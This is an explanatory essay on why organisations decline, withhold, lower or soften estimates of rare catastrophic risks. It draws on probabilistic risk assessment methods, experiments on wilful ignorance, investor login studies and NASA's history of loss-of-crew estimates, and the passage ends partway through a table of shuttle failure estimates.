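# Why organisations resist quantifying low-probability catastrophic risks

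## What a risk estimate is and what refusing one can mean

Quantifying a rare catastrophe means estimating the probability of an extremely harmful outcome that has few or no past cases to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, first developed such estimates for power plants in the 1970s and still relies on estimates of this kind, according to its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Space agencies, power companies, car makers, physics laboratories, research funders, intelligence services and AI developers have at times declined to produce a number or have withheld one they produced. A common defence is that the number would mean very little. This is sometimes true, depending on what the number represents and how it could be estimated.

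### What the number means

Risk analysts usually split the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what would follow. This definition comes from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, and the nuclear industry especially uses it, as the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) notes. A probability answers only the second question. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* adds a fourth, how confident the analysts are in their answers, which causes most of the difficulty for rare catastrophes.

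A probability also needs a unit. "One in 10,000" could be the chance per flight, per year, or over the whole life of a machine, which are very different risks. If the chance of disaster on each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a vehicle has a 1 in 200 chance of killing its crew on each flight, the chance of losing at least one crew over 100 flights is about 39%. A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year has roughly a 0.4% chance over 40 years, but an industry running 100 such reactors for 40 years has about a 33% chance of at least one case of core damage. Choosing a short unit can therefore make a risk sound small without anyone lying.

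Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) distinguish two kinds of probability in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a survey of published estimates for threats to civilisation. A frequency comes from repeated past observations, while a degree of belief is something a person holds in advance and revises as evidence arrives. A car insurer can use frequencies, but an event that has never happened has no frequency to observe, so its probability has to be somebody's degree of belief. This does not make the number arbitrary, because whoever states it has to give reasons, which other people can then challenge.

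### Counting, modelling and asking

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to count past events. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) observes that tens of thousands of people die in car accidents in the United States every year, so estimating the rate doesn't require a theory of how drivers go wrong. Rare catastrophes leave no such record. In an example from Beard and colleagues, if asteroids of a certain size struck the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century of records would have about a 67% chance of containing no strike, in which case a naive count would put the risk at zero.

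Analysts can get a little more out of the historical record by counting near misses, or by assuming that events follow a regular distribution and estimating the frequency of large ones from that of small ones, as researchers have done for solar flares and influenza pandemics. But the second kind of estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher, Love, who compared his own estimate for extreme solar storms with an earlier one and could only conclude that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

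Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into chains of failures, gives each a probability and combines them into a total. The analyst picks the outcome to prevent, lists the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimates how often each occurs. An event tree shows how the plant might respond. Fault trees show which combinations of broken parts would disable each safety system, and a separate analysis estimates how often the operators will make mistakes. The method is attractive because pipes and pumps fail often enough for there to be records, even if the catastrophe itself has never happened.

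In an invented example, a chemical plant will explode if its cooling stops. This happens if either the mains power fails and the backup generator does not start, or a cooling pipe breaks and the valve that should isolate the break sticks. Both failures in a pair have to occur (an AND gate), so the analyst multiplies the probabilities. Either pair is enough to cause an explosion (an OR gate), so she adds the two results.

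| Branch | Starting event, per year | Chance that the safeguard fails | Result, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Pipe | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Either | | | 0.0011, or about 1 in 900 |

(Strictly she should subtract the chance that both branches occur at once, which here is too small to matter.)

The power branch makes up about nine tenths of the total, so the plant should spend its money there. Suppose it buys a second, identical generator. If the two fail independently, the chance that neither starts is 0.01 × 0.01, and the total falls to about 1 in 9,000 a year. But identical generators may share a bad batch of fuel or a manufacturing flaw. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves of similar design, working in the same environment, whose chance of failing together is higher than their separate failure rates imply. If one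 generator failure in ten has a cause that stops both machines, the plant's total is about 1 in 4,800 a year. This one assumption, which is easy to leave out, nearly doubles the estimate.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds that a single number cannot represent the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so it reports a distribution of values. The distribution still covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Youngblood and Dezfuli, who strongly support PRA, argue that for a new system the result is at best a rough upper limit on how reliable the system will eventually become. The first few flights of new launch vehicles have tended to be relatively risky, because of faults that nobody had foreseen or taken seriously enough. After the reactor accidents in Japan in 2011, critics complained that PRA estimates for major accidents were much lower than a simple count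 of accidents worldwide would suggest. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) records that the NRC commissioner who ordered a reply suspected the critics of oversimplifying. He may have been right, since a worldwide count combines very different reactors, but the PRA estimates could still be too low because they leave out accidents that nobody imagined.

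When there is little data and no good model, organisations can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists and combining them. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) tells organisers to define the question, give every panel member the same evidence, train the panel in estimating probabilities, and make members defend their judgements in workshops before anyone combines the answers. The aim is to represent the range of informed opinion in the field. Nuclear licensees have used the method for earthquake hazards, and the US Department of Energy used it to estimate the chance of volcanic activity at a nuclear waste repository. Expert elicitation also supplies many of the inputs to PRAs, so the methods overlap in practice.

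Expert elicitation gathers existing knowledge and, as the NRC concedes, does not necessarily create more. It is also hard to tell which experts to trust. Some procedures give more weight to people who do well on test questions with known answers, but Beard and colleagues point out that nobody can test a person's record on unprecedented catastrophes. Even forecasters with an excellent record on world events did significantly worse on questions about events more than twelve months away.

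### Why a very small probability is hard to check

Suppose that an organisation does produce a figure of 1 in 10,000. Experience will not confirm it for a very long time. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the chance of n clean independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a run that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

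(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons as a reminder that a complication they have not yet seen can still happen. Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations. The paper gives the rule for n above 30, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes it as very accurate for large n.

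Supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A rocket that flew every week would need 577 years, and a fleet of 100 reactors would need 300 years without an accident. Fifty clean flights, which many managers would find reassuring, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 6%. The trials also have to be alike, but engineers keep modifying the machine. An analyst can't avoid the problem by combining 3/n bounds on all the parts, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, the pessimism in each bound compounds.

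Outcomes can also discredit a very low estimate much sooner than they can confirm it. If an estimate of 1 in 10,000 were right, the chance of a disaster within the first 100 trials would be only about 1%, so a disaster that early would discredit the estimate. But the organisation that published it could not show within anyone's career that it was right. Even an honest organisation therefore has reason to be wary of publishing a low figure. For extremely small figures, the safety argument behind the number may also be mistaken.

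### What the number is for

Many uses of the number do not require it to be exact. The owner of the chemical plant can compare a second generator with a better valve even if all the inputs are somewhat wrong, since many of the errors affect both options. She can also rank the contributors to the risk to see what to fix first. Youngblood and Dezfuli count this ranking among the main benefits of a scenario-based model, and NRC inspectors use PRA results to decide which systems to focus on.

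Setting limits requires a more accurate estimate. A limit is the most risk that a regulator or agency thinks a given activity justifies, and an estimate just below the limit is not much help if it might be ten times too low.

A number also lets outsiders hold an organisation to account, and of all its uses this is the one an organisation has most reason to dislike. According to Youngblood and Dezfuli, anyone who claims a small failure probability for a particular system is claiming an engineering achievement: the generators start, somebody tests the valves, and the maintenance happens. Outsiders can ask whether the organisation is living up to that claim, and who looked at a figure of 1 in 100 and decided to go ahead.

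### Declining, withholding, lowering and substituting

"Refusing to quantify" a risk can mean several things. An organisation may decline to produce an estimate, or it may produce one and withhold it from the public, a regulator or the people who have to decide. The distinction matters for blame, since withholding an estimate implies that somebody inside the organisation knew what the analysis had found.

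Lowering an estimate under pressure is harder to spot, because a number does appear. A PRA result can fall for a good reason, such as the addition of a redundant pump that reduces the risk. But an analyst can also leave the hardware unchanged and enter a lower failure rate for the existing pump, assume that operators make fewer errors, or stop modelling once the total looks acceptable. Youngblood and Dezfuli recall that the NRC once required all American nuclear plants to examine themselves for vulnerabilities to severe accidents. The NRC set no official target for the resulting figures, yet most plants reported values comfortably within the target they perceived. This may be a sign that estimates were lowered, but perhaps the plants really were that safe. To show that an estimate was lowered under pressure, one would want an earlier, higher figure and no change in the design or the evidence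 that could explain the difference.

Verbal substitution means giving a word such as "low" or "remote" when someone asked for a number or the speaker could have given one. Beard and colleagues found that experts on existential risk tended to do this, hedging otherwise precise estimates with vague language. Such words are very hard to prove wrong. One reader may take "remote" to mean 1 in 50 and another 1 in a million, and the author can agree with both. A word with a published probability range is easier to hold the author to, because readers can look up what it means. An organisation can also combine verbal substitution with withholding, by keeping its number private and publishing only the word.

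### Why an organisation might refuse

In psychological explanations, the reluctance comes from individuals. People may find the thought of catastrophe unpleasant or not believe that it could happen. They may also choose not to learn freely available information that bears on their decision, which psychologists call information avoidance.

Institutional explanations focus on rules, routines and professional habits. American reactor regulations, for instance, often call for engineering practices that add safety margins and successive layers of protection, rather than a probability. An engineer trained in such a system could work conscientiously for decades without being asked for a probability, and the standard paperwork might have no place to record one.

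Incentive-based explanations start from who the number would harm. A high figure may lead to a project losing its funding or a company being sued. The stakes can also be much smaller. Beard and colleagues think that existential risk researchers leave out uncertainty and method mainly for reputational reasons, because admitting uncertainty makes an author look less credible and setting out the reasoning makes it easier for others to find mistakes.

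The technical objection is that the data or models are too weak for a number to be informative. It would hold even if everyone involved were brave and disinterested. In an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke reports that risk scholars tend to treat some uncertainty as too extreme to quantify in practice. Youngblood and Dezfuli state the objection more exactly. When data are sparse, the result depends heavily on the prior (the probabilities the analyst assigned before looking at the data), and often nobody can justify one prior over another. One remedy they discuss is to run the analysis with a set of reasonable priors. If all of them lead to the same decision, the uncertainty does not matter for that decision. If the results fall on both sides of the risk limit, a single figure would hide this. The objection is therefore much stronger against a single figure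 than against a range, and an organisation that relies on it should be able to name the decision that the range fails to settle.

The same refusal can fit several of these explanations, so distinguishing them requires evidence that fits some but not others. If the organisation turns out to have an unpublished estimate, that counts against the claim that nobody could make one. It does not count against the claim that the figure would mislead, since bad estimates are easy to compute. A better test of that claim is whether the organisation publishes equally unreliable figures when they are flattering, because a sincere technical objection would apply to those too. It would also apply to reassuring words, since data too weak to support "1 in 100" are also too weak to support "negligible".

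Seeing what ends a refusal also helps identify its cause. If experts give numbers once someone promises them anonymity or legal protection, incentives were probably the obstacle. If they give numbers as soon as a new rule requires it, with no new data, the obstacle was probably institutional, although this is hard to separate from incentives because a new rule tends to change those too. If they are still reluctant in private, when nobody stands to lose anything, the cause looks more psychological.

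An unpublished exercise by David Manheim, described by Beard and colleagues, shows that experts can have several reasons for resisting an estimate. Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease for the probability of a natural disease that kills a billion people. They had little practice with probabilities and tended to deny that this could ever happen. He pointed to other kinds of natural catastrophe, asked for a fundamental reason why this one was impossible, and had them think through what properties the disease would need. He then got useful answers and a reasonable degree of agreement, although one expert held out, arguing that public health responses would always be sufficient. The experts still did not want to be quoted, because they thought even discussing the subject could harm their reputations. The evidence about disease had not changed during these conversations, so weak data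 cannot have been the whole obstacle. Disbelief and unfamiliarity with probabilities account fairly well for the initial resistance, and concern about reputation for the refusal to be quoted. The exercise could not establish whether the estimates were any good.

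## Experiments on people who choose not to know

Psychological explanations for resisting an estimate assume that people sometimes prefer not to know something useful. According to standard decision theory, they never should if the information is free. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant thinks there is a 10% chance that her backup generator is faulty. A new one costs $30,000, and leaving a faulty one in place would cost her $200,000 on average. Without more information, she should keep the generator, at an expected cost of 10% × $200,000 = $20,000. If an engineer offers to test it for free, she can replace it only if it is faulty, which lowers her expected cost to 10% × $30,000 = $3,000 and makes the test worth $17,000 to her.

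If a new generator cost $300,000, she would leave the old one in place whatever the engineer found, and the test would be worth nothing. But it could not be worth less than nothing, because she can always ignore the result and do what she was going to do anyway. In general:

average, over all possible results, of the best expected outcome given each result ≥ best expected outcome without the result

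Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Attention*, describe the standard economic account, in which nobody would deliberately avoid free information if it had no emotional effect.

The argument assumes that the owner can absorb the result without effort, that it does not upset her, and that nobody, including the owner herself, will judge her more harshly for leaving the generator alone once she knows it is faulty. These assumptions often fail for real people, and researchers disagree about which of them matters most.

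### The hidden-payoff experiment

The best-known experiment concerns the fear of being judged. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, a paper published in 2007, had one person choose between two options, A and B, which paid money to the chooser and to a second person who had no say. There were two possible sets of payoffs, in dollars:

| Option | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
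|---|---|---|
| A | 6 for the chooser, 1 for the other | 6 for the chooser, 5 for the other |
| B | 5 for the chooser, 5 for the other | 5 for the chooser, 1 for the other |

In a comparison group, choosers could see that their interests conflicted with the other person's. About three quarters of them gave up a dollar and chose B, so that the other person got 5 dollars instead of 1. In the hidden version, choosers knew their own payoffs but not the other person's, and they knew that the two possible sets of payoffs were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which set applied, and although this was free, about 44% did not. Among those who did not click, everyone whose interests conflicted with the other person's took the 6 dollars.

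A little algebra shows why this is odd. Suppose a chooser values each dollar for the other person as much as w dollars for herself. When she can see that interests conflict, she prefers B if 5 + 5w is greater than 6 + w, that is, if w is above 1/4. In the hidden version, taking A without looking is worth 6 + 3w to her on average, since the other person gets either 1 or 5. If w is above 1/4 and she clicks before choosing, she gets 5 + 5w when interests conflict and 6 + 5w when they agree, an average of 5.5 + 5w, which is greater than 6 + 3w. So everybody who would choose B with the payoffs in view ought to click. The quarter or so who openly chose A had no reason to click, but that still leaves nearly a fifth of the choosers who didn't click even though they apparently cared enough about the other person to give up a dollar.

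The basic finding has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment that controlled for other explanations. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed the literature and could calculate avoidance rates for 14 published papers, which ranged from 16% to 73% with a median of 44%. Across these papers, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) avoided learning how their choice would affect somebody else. Experimenters have found the behaviour on paper as well as on screens, with charities in place of the second person, and in some studies when staying ignorant cost participants money.

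*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) is the largest meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of these experiments. It covers 56 comparisons between treatments, with 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when experimenters provided the information. The drop is presumably much smaller than 40 points because many who did not look would have favoured themselves even if they had known.

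Pooling published experiments can exaggerate an effect if journals reject dull results. *Willful Ignorance*, an early abstract from the same project, gives some reassurance on this. It covers 34 papers from a search that included a request for unpublished work. Publication status did not explain the differences in how people chose, and neither did the country or whether the participants were students.

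### Excuses, inattention and hard choices

It is much less clear why people do not click. Vu and colleagues favour the explanation that ignorance gives people an excuse. People want the extra money and still want to think of themselves as decent, and they can have both if they never learn that the other person lost out. The alternative explanation is that participants are lazy, confused or not paying attention.

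To test whether people avoid information on purpose or just don't pay attention, Vu and colleagues compared people who chose to see the payoffs with people who were shown them automatically. Both groups had the same information when they decided. Dinerstein (2023) explains the reasoning in *Willful Ignorance*, a summary of the meta-analysis for general readers. If people fail to look only through inattention, those who look should be no more generous than those who are shown the payoffs. But if people who are tempted to be selfish stay ignorant on purpose, those who look should be more generous. The people who chose to look did behave more altruistically than those who were shown the payoffs.

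This is weaker evidence for excuse-making than it seems. Someone who does not care at all about the other person has no reason to click and needs no excuse. Because such people don't click, those who do look more generous as a group. Big Think, a science news site, reported that the meta-analysis could not rule out inattention as an explanation.

*Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), which reports a more recent experiment, points out that A is the only sensible choice for anyone who has not looked. It pays them a dollar more, and the other person can expect 3 dollars either way. People who don't look, whether from boredom or for any other reason, will therefore make the "selfish" choice, so an experimenter can't infer a selfish motive from it.

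The researchers recruited 878 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them make several decisions over ten days. Some decisions divided money between the participant and a charity, as in the original experiment. Others divided money between two charities, where one option gave more in total and the other was fairer. In the remaining two decisions, one charity received the same amount under both options and the second charity received more under one of them, so there was no trade-off. Participants made each kind of decision once with all the payoffs visible and once with some hidden behind a button.

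| What the participant was dividing | Did not look | Shift in choices when looking was optional |
|---|---|---|
| Own money against a charity's | 22.5% | 12.1 points towards the selfish option |
| Money between two charities, fairness against total | 20.4% | 12.5 points towards the larger total |
| Charity money, one option plainly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points towards the worse option |

People avoided the information almost as often when they had nothing to gain from ignorance. When none of their own money was involved, a fifth of them still did not look at how their choice would affect a charity, so they can't have been looking for an excuse to be selfish. One explanation, suggested by tho Pesch and colleagues, is that some people dislike having to trade one good thing against another, and not looking spares them the decision. That trade-off was absent when one option was plainly better,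 so the only obvious reason left for not looking is inattention or lack of interest.

Because the same people made all the decisions, tho Pesch and colleagues could also estimate how many of them behaved like excuse-makers. When the participant's own money was at stake, 41% of the decisions not to look came from people who had looked in both of the other situations. Only 52% of those people had been generous when they could see the payoffs and selfish when they could avoid them, while another 43% were selfish both times. Multiplying 41% by 52% gives about 21%. Other researchers had used a cruder method, which subtracts the avoidance rate for two charities from the rate for one's own money. This gives 9% (2.1 of 22.5 percentage points).

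The 21% is probably too low, because it counts anyone who never looked as inattentive, and such a person could be bored by one decision but want an excuse in another. People who dropped out of the study were also less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed, and those who stayed became more likely to look as the days went on. Even so, only a very large correction would make excuses the main motive in this sample. Grossman and Hua describe a 2023 experiment by Exley and Kessler that also found a large role for inattention and a smaller one for self-image. They also cite Momsen and Ohndorf, who argued the same year that inattention can't fully explain why people choose not to know.

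Judging by a separate questionnaire, the people who switched from generous to selfish fell between the kindest and the most selfish participants. This fits quite well with the idea that not knowing served as an excuse, since a firmly generous person would want to know and a firmly selfish one would not need an excuse, having no objection to looking selfish.

### When people look and when they do not

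Small changes to the experiment can greatly affect how many people avoid information. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fewer still when the payoffs appeared unless they opted out. Laziness doesn't seem to fully explain this, since Grossman and Hua note that participants readily go to the trouble of looking when ignorance no longer gives them an excuse for a selfish choice. They also report that people avoid information more under time pressure, and less when being fair costs them less.

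Other results are harder to explain. In a 2025 experiment, participants avoided information much less often when they decided whether to look on one screen and how to divide the money on the next, but an earlier comparison of the same two layouts had found almost no difference. In pilot studies, small changes to the wording of the instructions had disproportionately large effects. Researchers have also failed to find the effect in a Norwegian sample, in some experiments with donations, and in games where one player decides how to repay another's trust. Grossman and Hua call wilful ignorance "robust, yet contextually sensitive", which seems fair, but this sensitivity makes the avoidance rate difficult to predict in a new setting.

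The presence of another person can also affect whether choosers look at the information. In the Norwegian experiment, which Lind, Nyborg and Pauls published in 2019, 94% of choosers looked when they knew that a third person might show them the information anyway. This effect did not always appear in later work. Bartling, Engl and Weber found in 2014 that even deliberate ignorance can shield people from blame.

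Soraperra and colleagues then set up a market in which advisers who knew the consequences offered their services to choosers. Choosers who did not want to know sought out advisers who would keep quiet, so the market did little to reduce ignorance. In an experiment by Mol and colleagues, some third parties went along with a chooser's wish to stay ignorant, but most shared or withheld the information according to their own preferences. Someone who wants to stay ignorant may therefore need to be able to pick the adviser.

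### Investors who stop looking

People also avoid information when nobody else stands to lose. In *The ostrich effect*, Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) studied investors, who usually learn from the news whether the stock market rose or fell but have to log in to see how their own savings did. They attribute the avoidance to people feeling more strongly about what they know for certain than about what they only suspect.

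Their model can be reduced to one line if one leaves out risk aversion. Let p be the public news, positive if the market rose and negative if it fell. An investor who doesn't look feels p now. She has not fully adjusted to the news, so she feels a further θp later, when she finally sees her account. An investor who looks now feels (1 + α)p, where α measures how much looking intensifies the feeling, and has then got it over with. The difference between looking and not looking is:

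(1 + α)p − (p + θp) = (α − θ)p

If α is larger than θ, she is better off looking after hearing good news and looking away after hearing bad news. If θ is larger, she does the opposite, because she would rather get the bad news over with at once. The theory allows both types of people, so researchers have to check which is more common.

Karlsson and colleagues used two sets of records. One covered the Swedish state pension system from January 2002 to October 2004, by which time 5.3 million Swedes had accounts. The other covered online logins at Vanguard, an American investment company, from January 2006 to June 2008. They compared the number of logins each day with how far the stock index stood above or below its average over the previous four days, adjusting for the day of the week and for the amount of trading. When the index was one percentage point higher, Swedes looked at their accounts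 120 to 140 more times a day, out of an average of about 9,800. At Vanguard there were 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, out of about 417,000. Karlsson and colleagues named this pattern of looking less after bad news the ostrich effect, borrowing a term from earlier work in finance. (Real ostriches do not bury their heads, as they acknowledge.)

Daily totals can't show whether particular people were looking away. Newspapers may also write more about the market when it rises, although Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that they do. Sicherman and colleagues addressed the first problem by following individual Vanguard accounts through 2007 and 2008, and found that logins fell by 9.5% after market declines. But people who held only bonds logged in more often when the stock market fell. This difference is hard to explain by news coverage, which bondholders and shareholders both see, but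 it makes sense if people log in when they expect to enjoy what they find.

Bank customers also seem to avoid unwelcome information. *The Ostrich in Us*, a study of bank records that include logins, found that people check their accounts more when they have more cash and when income arrives. They check less once they are overdrawn, and even less as the overdraft grows. Overdrawn customers arguably have the most to gain from knowing their balance, since they could act on it.

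People may also look again at information they already have. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) used login records from a stockbroker to show that investors pay disproportionate attention to good news about their shares that they have already seen. They can't be doing this to learn anything. This habit also affects their trading, because it changes how often they log in. "Information avoidance" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what investors do, since the same person may look repeatedly at a share that has risen and avoid looking at one that has fallen.

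*The Meerkat Effect* (Gherzi, Egan and colleagues, 2014) found almost the reverse in the logins of 617 British clients of Barclays Wealth Management between 2004 and 2009. These investors logged in more after the market rose, as the ostrich effect would suggest, but also more after it fell. This was still true when Gherzi and colleagues left out logins that led to a trade, and at weekends, when nobody could trade.

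The Vanguard customers mostly held retirement plans, whereas Barclays had invited only clients who made more than one trade a year, and about 3% of those invited completed the survey. Bad news is more useful to active traders, because they can decide to sell. Karlsson and colleagues had allowed for this in their full model, where the value of a possible trade can outweigh the unpleasantness of looking. The weekend logins fit this explanation less well, although worried investors could be planning what to do on Monday. If this explanation is right, people who can act on bad news are less inclined to avoid it.

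### Huntington's disease

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, who decline genetic testing. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation. When the study appeared, no treatment could stop the disease, but the test result could still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to have children, how much to save or when to retire. Sicherman and colleagues cite the study among those in which people avoid information that would help them make decisions.

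The excuse that worked in the hidden-payoff experiment explains little here, because the person who declines the test is mainly giving up information about her own future. Dread is a more natural explanation, since she can hope while she remains untested and a positive result would end that hope for good. In the investor model's terms, she already has the preliminary bad news and is putting off the definitive news. Her choice may be reasonable if she values years of hope more than better plans. The standard result does not include the value of hope because it treats information only as an aid to decisions.

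### Different motives for the same behaviour

An investor who looks away from a loss is avoiding a feeling, but a chooser who leaves the other person's payoff hidden may be avoiding an obligation, since once she knows, she has to give up a dollar or admit to herself that she would rather keep it. One way to distinguish these motives is to remove the obligation. People who feared only the obligation should then be happy to look, as many of Grossman's participants were, while people who dread the news itself would still refuse.

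Some people avoid information to protect themselves from their own bad decisions. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who check their accounts less when markets fall also tend to trade less at those times, which may keep them from overreacting. In sharing experiments, a few participants decline to find out what they themselves would earn, apparently to avoid being tempted to give less. Grossman and Hua describe this behaviour as rare and fragile, but it shows that people do not always choose ignorance for selfish reasons.

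A simpler reason for not looking is effort. An investor who rarely trades may have better things to do than check prices, and economists who study "rational inattention" assume that people weigh the effort of paying attention against the benefit. This does not contradict the standard result, which assumes that information is free, but it makes it hard to prove a darker motive just from the fact that someone did not look.

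### Whether avoidance belongs to the person

Evidence is mixed on whether the same people avoid information in every setting, as one would expect if they simply disliked it. Vanguard customers who looked away from falling markets in 2007 were more likely to do so again in 2008, so the tendency lasted at least a year in the same kind of decision. It was stronger among men and wealthier investors. But Gherzi and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the Vanguard analysis, only about 14% of accounts showed a statistically significant link between the market and logins, partly because many people logged in too rarely for a link to be detected. Of that 14%, 79% looked less after falls and 21% looked more.

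The experiment with charities tested each participant in several situations. Two thirds looked at the information every time. Among the rest, about a quarter never looked, 30% didn't look only when their own money was at stake, and 16% didn't look only when they had to choose between two charities. That last group was more generous than those who avoided information only when their own money was at stake. So a person who avoids one uncomfortable fact may be willing to learn another, and the situation seems to matter at least as much as temperament.

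### Who took part and what they stood to lose

Most hidden-payoff experiments used university students, though more recent ones have often used paid online workers. According to Dinerstein, all 22 studies in the meta-analysis came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. A large cross-cultural study in 2025 found wilful ignorance elsewhere too. The stakes were tiny. In the original experiment, the chooser could lose one dollar by choosing fairly, and the other person could lose four dollars if she didn't.

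The investors had real savings at risk, but they were not representative of the public either. The Barclays clients had an average income of £76,616, against about £30,000 for Britain as a whole, and 93% of them were men. Both they and the Vanguard customers were investing for themselves, and nobody asked them to justify not logging in. Both groups also only had to read an existing figure, so it is unclear whether an expert who has to produce one would behave the same way.

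## NASA and the chance of losing a crew, from Apollo to Artemis II

NASA's engineers have to produce their own risk estimates, and their managers may dislike the results. Over about sixty years, NASA has abandoned risk estimates, produced implausibly low ones and published alarming ones. In March 2026, shortly before NASA sent four people around the Moon, its officials would not state a loss-of-crew probability, the estimated chance that the crew will die on a mission.

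### The Apollo estimate

During the Apollo programme, NASA hired General Electric to estimate the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home safely, and General Electric put it at "less than 5 percent". IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) attributes this account to Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer in the Apollo years. According to Cohen, the head of NASA felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and disbanded the effort. NASA then "studiously stayed away" from numerical risk assessment.

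If Cohen was right, NASA withheld an estimate because it feared the publicity. But this is one man's recollection about two decades later, and NASA's own guide to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) presents a similar story as a legend. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) states as fact that NASA stopped analysing risk to avoid public concern. Jones works at a NASA research centre, but he repeats the quotations in the 1989 article, so his paper does not independently confirm the claim.

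Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, agreed that NASA dropped the study ("we threw all that garbage out and got down to work") but gave a different reason. He thought a test showed only how a machine behaved under particular conditions, which could make engineers too confident or too worried, and that safety came from careful design.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, give a third reason. NASA was open to quantitative analysis when Apollo began, but its analysts allowed for uncertainty by entering higher failure rates than they expected. If a Moon landing has 20 steps that must all work, and each has a 99% chance of working, the mission has about an 82% chance of success. If an analyst cautiously enters 86% for each step instead, the calculated chance falls to about 5%.

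Apollo's results suggest that the estimate was far too low. Astronauts landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and all seven crews came home. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the odds of succeeding at least six times would be about 1 in 10 million. NASA made the spacecraft safer along the way, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, but these improvements are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

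Cautious inputs explain why the figure was wrong, but not why NASA gave up the method instead of correcting the inputs. Perhaps the head of NASA did fear the headlines, or perhaps nobody knew how to do better. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that the methods were in their infancy and the necessary software did not exist. But they also record that a few years later people at NASA were casually quoting failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight, with little justification. Anyone who sincerely thought failure probabilities were meaningless should have objected to these as well.

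### Ranking failures without probabilities

NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis instead of probabilities. Engineers asked how each part of the hardware could fail and ranked the part by the worst possible result. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, "Criticality 2" if it could end the mission, and "Criticality 3" otherwise. The letter R marked a part with a backup.

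This is useful for finding weak points, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon regard it as a first step towards a PRA. But the ranking ignores how likely each failure is. A bolt whose failure would kill the crew, but which breaks once in a million flights, ranks above a pair of pumps that back each other up, even if both pumps fail together once in 200 flights. When NASA reviewed its list of critical items after the Challenger accident of 1986, the list grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. No budget could cover fixing them all, and the ranking did not show which to fix first.

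The approach suited the way engineers worked. They traditionally handle reliability with safety factors, building a part to bear, say, twice the load they expect. This usually makes the part safer, but it doesn't give the probability that the part will fail, and a factor of two may add much more safety to one system than to another. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell also told IEEE Spectrum that engineers as proud of their designs as NASA's might take a PRA as an insult, because it implies that the design isn't perfect. Engineers could resist PRA for either reason, the first institutional and the second psychological, without anyone hiding anything.

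### Four estimates for one launch

The space shuttle, which first flew in 1981, was a reusable spaceplane that took off with the help of two large solid-fuel boosters. In the early 1970s President Nixon, Congress and the White House budget office all doubted that it was worth the money, so NASA presented it as cheap and routine. A 1969 NASA planning report had already called for passenger safety comparable to commercial jets. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, later said that under this political pressure some people "began to confuse desire with reality" and judged the risk by what they thought acceptable, without checking what it actually was.

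NASA still had to produce some numbers, because it planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe with a plutonium power source, and a presidential directive required a safety review of any launch of nuclear material. IEEE Spectrum traced the resulting studies:

| Source | Chance of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier solid-fuel rockets | 1 in 34 to 1 in 59 | Past launches |
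| Wiggins study, 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Failure rates assumed by a committee |
| Teledyne study, 1983 | About 1 in 100 | Reanalysis of past launches |
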